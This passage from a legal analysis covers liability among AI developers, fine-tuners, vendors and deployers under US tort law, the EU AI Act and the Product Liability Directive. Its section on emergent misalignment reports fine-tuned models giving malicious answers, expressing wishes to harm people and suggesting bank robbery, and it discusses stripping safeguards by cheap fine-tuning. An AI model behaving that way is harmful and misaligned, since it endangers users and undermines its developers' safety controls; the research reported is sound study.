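A developer may be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. The patient's lawyers would look for an internal test in which the model misread dates, then ask whether the developer had told its customers. This claim can succeed even if the fault was difficult to fix, because a warning is easy to give.

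The usual obstacle to a failure-to-warn claim is showing that a warning would have made a difference. The claim fails if the person ignored the product's existing warnings or already knew about the danger. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted this as enough at that stage, without requiring her to show that she usually read warnings. Courts in some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning.

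In a supply chain, the person who can act on a warning is often not the person who gets hurt. The dialysis patient could have done nothing with a notice about date formats, but the vendor could have added a check to its harness, and the hospital could have asked a clerk to confirm each cancellation. The patient would therefore have to show that the vendor or the hospital would have acted on a warning. If the developer sent the vendor a clear warning and the vendor ignored it, the developer has a strong defence, and the patient has a better claim against the vendor.

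### Aiding another company's wrong

Someone who knowingly helps another person commit a tort can be liable for it. The claimant must prove that the other person committed the tort and that the defendant actually knew about it and gave substantial assistance. Proving that the defendant should have known is not enough.

Garcia relied on research by Google employees, some of whom had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Judge Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman objects that Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the problem after 2021. The inference does look weak compared with the precedent the judge cited, in which Wells Fargo's own fraud investigator had examined a swindler's bank accounts and quickly concluded that something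 unusual was happening. Google's employees had studied the dangers of Google's models, which falls short of knowing that another company's later app was defective.

The ruling on assistance has to be reconciled with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the United States Supreme Court unanimously held that Twitter and other platforms had not aided a terrorist attack by the Islamic State, whose supporters used their services. The platforms had treated the group like any other user. Judge Conway distinguished Google's services because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. On that reasoning, a standard API account that anyone can open is much like a Twitter account, while a team of engineers assigned to one customer is more like what Google allegedly provided.

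The Supreme Court has since limited suppliers' liability in copyright law as well. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that the provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, as shown by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it, and that knowledge alone was not enough. *Cox* does not change the rules on aiding a tort under state law, but suppliers of models will cite it. It also exposes a difficulty with *Garcia*, because Google allegedly tailored its services to a customer, which is different from tailoring them to the customer's wrong.

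A claimant has a stronger case against a company that took part in the harmful decision. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in December 2025, concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If so, Microsoft knew about that failing and helped decide to release the model anyway. It would have been much less involved if it had only sold OpenAI computing power.

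### Open weights and fine-tuned models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use their copies, or correct or withdraw those copies. A negligence claim therefore has to focus on the decision to publish and the testing before it. In *Garcia*, the duty of care depended partly on the defendants' ability to control the risk. An open-weight developer could argue that it had no control when the injury happened, but it had complete control over whether to publish. A jury might also consider the benefits of publication, such as allowing independent researchers to study the model.

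The other claims are harder to bring. Product liability applies to commercial distribution, which may include giving a model away to promote another part of the business but almost certainly doesn't include a release with no commercial purpose. A claim for aiding would also rarely succeed, because publishing weights for everyone differs greatly from the tailored help Google allegedly gave.

It is also harder to prove that an open model was used to cause harm. A developer that provides its model through an API can keep records of what customers did with it, but it has no such records for a copy on someone else's computer. The victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which open model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, developers at least have to consider that a jury may find that choice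 careless.

Fine-tuning may move responsibility downstream. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a developer's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable, but he doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness. The answer should be different if the original model already made the same mistake and the fine-tuning left it in place, because the developer's negligence, or the defect in its component, would still be a cause of the injury.

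He is less certain about liability when someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards. Someone could download an open model, train it to ignore its protections against defamation and repost it. Holding the original developer liable for that could make open release too expensive for anyone to attempt. A developer that lets customers fine-tune through its own API has less of an excuse, because it can watch for attempts to remove safeguards and suspend the customer's access. A court could find it negligent for doing neither.

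## How statutes assign responsibility along the chain

In a negligence case, a court decides after the injury how much care a model developer owed and to whom. A legislature can settle part of this in advance by attaching duties to a role, such as developing a model or deploying one. Whoever fills the role owes those duties, without anyone having to prove that one company acted for another.

A lawyer needs to know which companies a statute covers, what moves a company from one role to another, and whether an injured person can sue under it. The European Union's AI Act defines roles in detail but gives victims no right to damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives them one, but only for certain kinds of harm. The United States has no federal equivalent of either.

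### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, according to the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

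The Act regulates models and systems separately, so one supply chain can contain two providers. In the booking example, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the platform vendor is the provider of the assistant, and the travel company is the deployer. The Act gives the fine-tuner no role of its own. Reed and colleagues find this vocabulary unhelpful and use a separate term for companies between the developer and the final user, because those companies modify the AI for a more specific use.

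Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. An assistant that changes hotel bookings is almost certainly not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the travel company also started using it to rank applicants for jobs in its call centre. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The travel company would then owe a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

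A company also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies an existing high-risk system or puts its own name on one, whether or not it controls the supplier. For example, an employer that sells a vendor's hiring tool under its own logo becomes a provider even if it doesn't know how the tool works, although the two companies can agree to allocate the duties differently.

Once the travel company becomes the provider of that particular system, the vendor stops being its provider but must still help the company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the vendor must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its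 standard terms might be enough, so many vendors will probably include one. A deployer that overlooked the sentence would have a provider's duties without the right to the information it needs to perform them.

Article 25 may also apply to the model developer. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model used in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer that publishes its weights could make such an agreement with companies it has never heard of. The licence might count as the agreement, but a licence written for everyone is unlikely to specify what the provider of a particular hiring tool needs.

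The 2026 amendments also mean that breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

### What the developer must tell companies downstream

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This duty applies even if nobody uses the model in a high-risk system. The developer must keep the information up to date, but it may protect its trade secrets.

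The platform vendor would receive this information, but the travel company would not unless it was also building a system, so it could miss a warning that the vendor did not pass on. The duty also does not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence with its weights and certain other information public, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetical steps.

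A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a provider by clearly forbidding the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If a vendor nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission (2025) would treat the vendor as the model's provider. The vendor would then have to provide documentation on how the model was trained, even though it did not train the model and may have no way to get that documentation.

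### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU AI Act does not specify how much a company must change a general-purpose model to become the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model, the Commission treats that as an indication of such an effect.

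Suppose the foundation model in the booking example has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights, and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The fine-tuner trains the model on 100,000 past exchanges between travellers and clerks, averaging 1,000 tokens each. It goes through the full set three times, for a total of 300 million tokens.

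| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for the fine-tuner | One third of the original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning for travel bookings | 6 × 70 billion × 300 million | 1.26 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuner has used less than 1/16,000 of the threshold. To exceed it, the company would need to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, a large project even for a leading developer. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

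A fine-tuner often won't know how much compute the developer used. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In the example, the substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a sixty-third of the threshold based on the developer's actual compute. A company that used 10²³ FLOP would therefore be a provider if the developer kept its training compute secret, but probably not if the developer disclosed it, so fine-tuners have good reason to ask for the figure in their contracts.

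Compute is a poor measure of some important changes. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training but may greatly increase the danger. The guidelines still allow a company that does this to be treated as a provider, because they call the one-third figure "indicative" and make a significant change in systemic risk the underlying test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed the threshold. A company that removed safeguards with little compute would rely on the FAQ.

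The Act applies without proof of agency, but it still matters whether one company acts on another's behalf. If the developer hires the fine-tuner to improve its model, the European Commission treats the work as part of the developer's own model, however much compute it takes. The fine-tuner can become a provider only if it acts independently. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding which of them modified the model. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers, so it may remain the only provider.

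A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The fine-tuner must then notify the Commission and take on the further duties for these models, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk.

### When the Act applies and who enforces it

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness reports.

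Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered because they are part of regulated products. The original date for hiring systems was 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed it, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

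Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit beforehand is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sold its first hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged. If the vendor replaced the foundation model inside the tool every few months, as many software companies do, the exemption would be harder to keep, because a regulator could argue that each replacement was a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

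The Act gives an injured person no right to damages. Someone who suspects a breach can complain to a national regulator, and a breach may help support a claim under national tort law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but abandoned the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive will be more useful to most people who suffer a physical injury.

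### Software and models as products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still covers those placed on the market earlier. Read literally, neither directive covers a product first placed on the market on 9 December itself, but a court would probably avoid that result.

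The Directive counts AI systems as products, whether customers use them over the internet or install them. But information is not a product, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a fault in the software or false information. Judge Conway drew a similar line between design and ideas in *Garcia*. The distinction should be easier to draw when software takes an action, such as cancelling a patient's transport.

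Suppose the dialysis patient lives in France, and the vendor first sold the hospital its transport assistant in 2027. The vendor is the assistant's manufacturer. The foundation model is probably a component, which can be intangible and can run on someone else's servers. If a defect in the model makes the assistant defective, the patient can claim against both the vendor and the developer. She does not need to show that either was careless, or that the developer helped integrate the model, as Google allegedly did in *Garcia*.

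The developer has a defence if the assistant's defect results from the vendor's design or instructions. This defence would probably protect the developer if the model had read the date correctly but the vendor's harness sent the cancellation twice. It would offer much less protection if the model regularly misread a common date format.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that AI makes mistakes would help the vendor less than similar notices helped the company in the Hangzhou case. Courts will have to decide how many mistakes people should expect from a language model. One misread date in a million might be acceptable in a tool that suggests restaurants but not in one that can cancel a dialysis patient's ride without anyone checking.

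The Directive does not compensate the travellers in the booking example, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so a European job applicant in Derek Mobley's position would also have to sue under another law.

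### Modified products and foreign manufacturers

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases an existing one or changes its nature.

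This test does not depend on compute. A fine-tuner that uses a few hundred million tokens to turn a general model into one that sets insulin doses would fall far below the Commission's threshold for a new provider, but it could easily count as a manufacturer under the European Union's Directive. A company therefore has to apply both tests to know its position.

The fine-tuner can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product it did not affect. This defence suits a machine better than a neural network, because further training may alter nearly every weight. The fine-tuner could give the original and modified models the same test. If both misread the same dates, for example, the fine-tuner has good evidence that the fault was already there.

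The original manufacturer may remain liable if the modification was within its control, which includes authorising or consenting to it. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own API seems to meet that description. The case is less clear for open weights, because their licence may expressly permit modification, but a general permission seems unlikely to make the developer responsible for every version that strangers produce. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial product on such software can be liable for the software's defects, but the people who wrote the software are not.

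If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The representative has a written mandate to perform specified tasks on the manufacturer's behalf, so it is likely to be the manufacturer's agent in the ordinary sense. The agent is therefore liable for its principal's defective product, even if it had no part in making it, which is the reverse of vicarious liability. The AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative, who could be a convenient defendant if the appointment also counts under the Directive.

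### Evidence and presumptions

The patient would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the connection between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. These disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case, so the patient has good reason to sue the developer as well as the vendor. If she sues only the vendor, she might get its logs but not the developer's test results.

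A court must also presume a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could count as such requirements once they apply. The Act gives victims no claim of their own, but a breach of it could then help them win one under the Directive.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The European Union gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and she does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand. The defendant can still rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that a clerk cancelled the ride.

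Developers could benefit greatly from a defence that applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This could leave victims with the same gap that Gabriel Weil sees in negligence. The Directive's preamble, however, would keep manufacturers liable for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. A developer may know that its model will sometimes behave unexpectedly without being able to discover a particular fault in advance, and courts will have to decide whether that general knowledge defeats the defence. Member states may also remove the defence, but new exceptions to it must be limited to specific kinds of products and justified by the public interest.

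### California's AB 316

AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers every company in the booking example, including the fine-tuner, and a company cannot avoid the rule by moving from one role to another.

The statute removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the injured person still has to establish negligence, a product defect or some other ground for liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another party's negligence. These arguments may be hard to distinguish from the forbidden one. A developer cannot tell a jury that its model acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the model did, and much of the same evidence could support both arguments.

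Srinivasan, in a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that AB 316 assumes a simpler supply chain than many now in use. One company's AI agent may pass part of a task to a second company's, which calls a third company's, without a person choosing that combination. Srinivasan objects that if their interaction causes harm, the statute does not specify which company loses the defence. The wording suggests that they all do. Srinivasan also raises the harder problem of finding out what each system contributed when there may be no record of the instructions and data passed between them.

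### Colorado's law and the AI LEAD Act

In 2024 Colorado passed a statute that, like the EU's AI Act, gave developers and deployers separate duties. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. As passed, it required both groups to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about the system's risks and limitations, while deployers had to assess its effects, notify the people affected and offer them a way to appeal. A company that intentionally and substantially modified a system took on a developer's duties. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

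Colorado's legislators postponed the 2024 law's start from February to June 2026, and then considered replacing it. The 2024 text is still a useful example of how to divide duties, but a company doing business in Colorado needs to check the current version.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Under the bill, the dialysis patient would no longer have to persuade an American court that software is a product, and the fine-tuner would face much the same question about substantial modification as in Europe.

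### Proposals to limit developers' liability

Other federal proposals would reduce developers' liability. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This would be a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

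The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

The case for a limit is strongest when a criminal deliberately misuses an ordinary capability, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a beginner who learns to program and breaks into a crypto wallet. Fifty different state rules could also make it hard to release a model nationally, and developers might respond by making their models refuse too many harmless requests.

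But negligence law already protects developers from liability for much of the misuse they had no reason to expect. A new limit on liability would make the most difference where they did have reason to expect misuse, for example from their own tests on biological weapons. The criminals in such a case could rarely pay for the harm. The EU has taken the opposite approach in its directive on defective products, which does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party also contributed to the harm, for instance by exploiting a security flaw.

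The phrase "third party's unlawful conduct" could also cover much more than crime. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool that rejects older applicants because of a bias in the foundation model. The employer is a third party and its discrimination is unlawful, so the developer might claim protection from state law even though the bias arose when the developer trained the model. A limit that covered only deliberate misuse the developer could not reasonably have prevented would avoid this result. It would also change existing law much less, so it may appeal less to the companies seeking protection.

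## Tracing a failure to its source and dividing the loss

Most of these claims and defences depend on what went wrong inside the product, which can be hard to establish. Even when a court knows which companies were at fault, it has to decide how much each one pays and who bears the shortfall if one cannot pay.

### Finding the cause

The basic method is to reproduce the failure and then change one thing at a time. In the booking example, an investigator would replay the messages from the week of the wrongful cancellations on a copy of the reservation system. Because a language model can respond differently to the same request, the investigator has to run each request many times and compare how often the assistant wrongly cancels before and after each change.

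| Step | What the investigator does | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Replays the original requests with the same model version, prompt and data | Vendor (logs), travel company (booking records), whoever hosts the model (version history) |
| Compare the models | Sends the same requests to the original and fine-tuned models | Developer (original model), fine-tuner (adapted model and training examples) |
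| Vary the prompt | Restores an earlier system prompt or rewrites an ambiguous line | Vendor or travel company, whichever wrote it |
| Vary the tools | Simulates a slow reservation system, or corrects the harness | Vendor |
| Vary the settings | Changes the assistant's permissions or adds human review | Travel company, sometimes vendor |

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. When Keeta confirms that its customer-service AI agent has made a mistake, it replays the conversation where feasible, changing the model, the written instructions and the tools one at a time. It also considers whether a timeout caused the problem, or whether the reviewer was wrong to call the conversation a failure. A change to the instructions shortly before a failure does not prove that the instructions caused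 it. Some cases keep the label "multi-cause or unknown".

Keeta can run these tests because it controls the model, instructions and tools. In the booking example, several companies would have to cooperate to run them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial adviser whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The adviser can search its logs and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. An outside investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can reach only less certain conclusions, and an injured customer usually starts with no more access than that.

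Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. If the developer updates its model without telling anyone, a later replay tests a different model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version was running as an open problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them, but accepts that a fuller investigation may be impossible when customers use services with "zero data retention". Keeping everything also puts privacy at risk, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that attackers can sometimes identify people from pseudonymised logs. The travel company should at least save the prompt, settings and model version as soon as complaints arrive, and a customer's lawyer should promptly ask all four companies to preserve their records.

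### When two faults combine

Suppose the harness repeats a customer's message after a slow response, and the fine-tuned model has learned to treat a repeated message as confirmation that the customer wants to cancel. An investigator replays 1,000 requests with each combination and counts the wrongful cancellations:

| Model | Corrected harness | Faulty harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10 |
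| Fine-tuned | 10 | 200 |

Correcting the harness would have prevented 190 of the 200 cancellations, and so would using the original model. The two figures add up to 380, so they cannot be each company's share of the 200. Nearly all of the loss required both faults, and further testing cannot divide it into percentage shares.

Fine-tuning can combine with the original training in a less obvious way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people, but a version trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked because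 they showed interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found it in other fields. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Mild misalignment appeared even when some of the data was correct, with 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples wrong.

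Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The same fine-tuning can therefore be much more dangerous with one developer's model than with another's.

The original training seems to be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that bad examples had strengthened patterns associated with toxic or sarcastic characters. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar patterns in open models to web pages about villains and domination, although fine-tuning on those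 pages did not reliably produce misbehaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its behaviour afterwards.

This supports the view that both companies can cause the behaviour, but it does not show that both were careless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Tice and colleagues tried four different sets of pre-training data and found the effect with all of them. A developer may therefore have had no safer data to choose.

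### What the companies could have foreseen

In 2024, a fine-tuner had little reason to expect that training a model on flawed code would make it malicious. A fine-tuner in late 2026 has had almost two years of published warnings and can check for the problem by asking the model unrelated questions before releasing it. Stopping training earlier may also prevent the problem. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in open models, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the improvement at the task. Early stopping worked much less well in training on bad medical advice, where the harm was closely tied to what the model was learning.

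The developer sometimes controls the better precaution. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give customers the intermediate versions they needed to choose when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein instead made smaller adjustments at each step of GPT-4o's training, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. A developer can also check the model's internal activity for early signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic pattern strengthen when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before their ordinary tests found anything wrong. A customer without access to that activity could not have seen this.

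These experiments used far worse data than a careful fine-tuner would. If a few hundred of the 100,000 booking conversations contained mistaken cancellations, the more likely result is an assistant that cancels too readily, which ordinary testing should catch. Failing to predict how the training would change the weights would not by itself excuse the fine-tuner, because in negligence it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

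### The evidence the *Mobley* claimants could not get

The claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' data on applicants to help show whether Workday's software disadvantaged certain applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order filed on 29 May 2026.

The judge who first ruled on Workday's bias tests considered them relevant but protected by attorney-client privilege, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. The privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not normally the underlying facts. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company, so disclosure could have revealed their thinking. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Workday claimed privilege over this selection and analysis, not over raw applicant data. Workday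 did not waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet, but it could lose the protection if it used favourable results to defend itself in court. Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling on 24 June.

The claimants could still test the software themselves if they had the raw data. But a party to a federal lawsuit only has to hand over what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and the judge held that Workday did not control its customers' data. The contracts said that customers owned the data and allowed them to ask a court to block disclosure. Because the data was on Workday's servers, Judge Lin sent back the question of whether Workday possessed it. Strydom reports that the answer in July was no, because the data was in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts barred it from freely accessing. Control in this sense concerns access to documents,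 which is a separate question from whether an employer has a right of control over Workday.

The claimants therefore have to seek the data from the employers. Some of the organisations they subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Judge Beeler did order Workday to produce its own equal-employment reports, because the company uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Those reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for data on its customers' applicants.

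Workday now uses the missing data as part of its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles the last step in the investigator's table, but it is weak evidence because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age for similar jobs. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

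A deployer cannot rely on its vendor's tests either. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate access to applicants' scores and any bias test results, and to test for disparities themselves. It also warns that a claimant may be able to cite missing records as a sign of discrimination. An employer's routine tests would probably not be privileged, so a bad result could help a claimant, especially if the employer did nothing about it. But without tests, an employer may be unable to show that its own settings were fair.

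### Who pays when one company is insolvent

Suppose the travellers sue all four companies in a state that allows negligence claims for purely financial loss. A jury finds every company negligent and assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the travel company, 20 per cent to the platform vendor, 30 per cent to the fine-tuner and 10 per cent to the model developer. The fine-tuner is insolvent and has no insurance.

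These percentages are a judgement about responsibility. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, juries should consider how risky each party's conduct was, what it knew about the risk, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. The replay results would help a jury assess the strength of that connection, but not how much blame the travel company deserves for letting the assistant cancel bookings without checks.

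Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the travellers recover $700,000 of their $1 million because the fine-tuner cannot pay any of its $300,000. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the full amount, and the travellers may collect it from any of them, though only once. A company that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others, which is called contribution. The rules on contribution determine which of the solvent companies bears the fine-tuner's $300,000.

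| Rule | Travellers' unpaid loss | Travel company pays | Vendor pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several; travellers collect from the travel company | $0 | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several; travellers collect from the developer | $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several; solvent companies share the missing amount | $0 | $571,429 | $285,714 | $142,857 |

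The second and third rows assume that contribution is limited to each company's own percentage, which leaves the missing share with whichever company paid the travellers. The developer could then pay four times its share because it was the easiest to collect from. In the last row, the solvent companies divide the $300,000 in proportion to their fault (4:2:1).

States differ on which rule applies. California imposes joint and several liability for economic losses such as these, but only several liability for harm such as pain and suffering. In Texas, a company generally has to be more than 50 per cent responsible before it owes the full amount, so the travellers would be left $300,000 short. The EU's Product Liability Directive provides for joint and several liability, which would help the dialysis patient in France.

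Several liability gives the solvent companies a reason to blame the insolvent fine-tuner. Every ten percentage points of fault they shift to it costs the travellers $100,000. The fine-tuner may have no lawyer in court and may have lost its training data, so the travellers would have to defend its work to protect their recovery.

Vicarious liability can fill this gap. If the vendor were vicariously liable for the fine-tuner's negligence, it would owe the fine-tuner's 30 per cent as well as its own 20 per cent, and the travellers would recover everything even under several liability. But one software company rarely controls another closely enough to be vicariously liable for it.

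Sometimes nobody can establish which company's mistake caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one of them hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California required each to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable when neither could. The travellers could use the same argument if the vendor and the fine-tuner had both been careless and either mistake could have caused the cancellations, but not if one of the two had taken reasonable care.

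A contract claim for breaking a promise to keep the rooms reserved would avoid most of these difficulties, because the travel company would owe the full $1 million whatever its share of the fault. Some states do not allow contribution towards a purely contractual debt, so whether the company can recover the other $600,000 may depend on what its suppliers agreed to pay.

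## How contracts shift liability between companies

The travel company's chances of recovering money from its suppliers depend largely on its contracts with them. Small customers usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms, while large ones may be able to negotiate. The clauses that have the largest financial effect are indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain claims, and liability caps, which limit what one party can claim from the other.

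### What the standard terms provide

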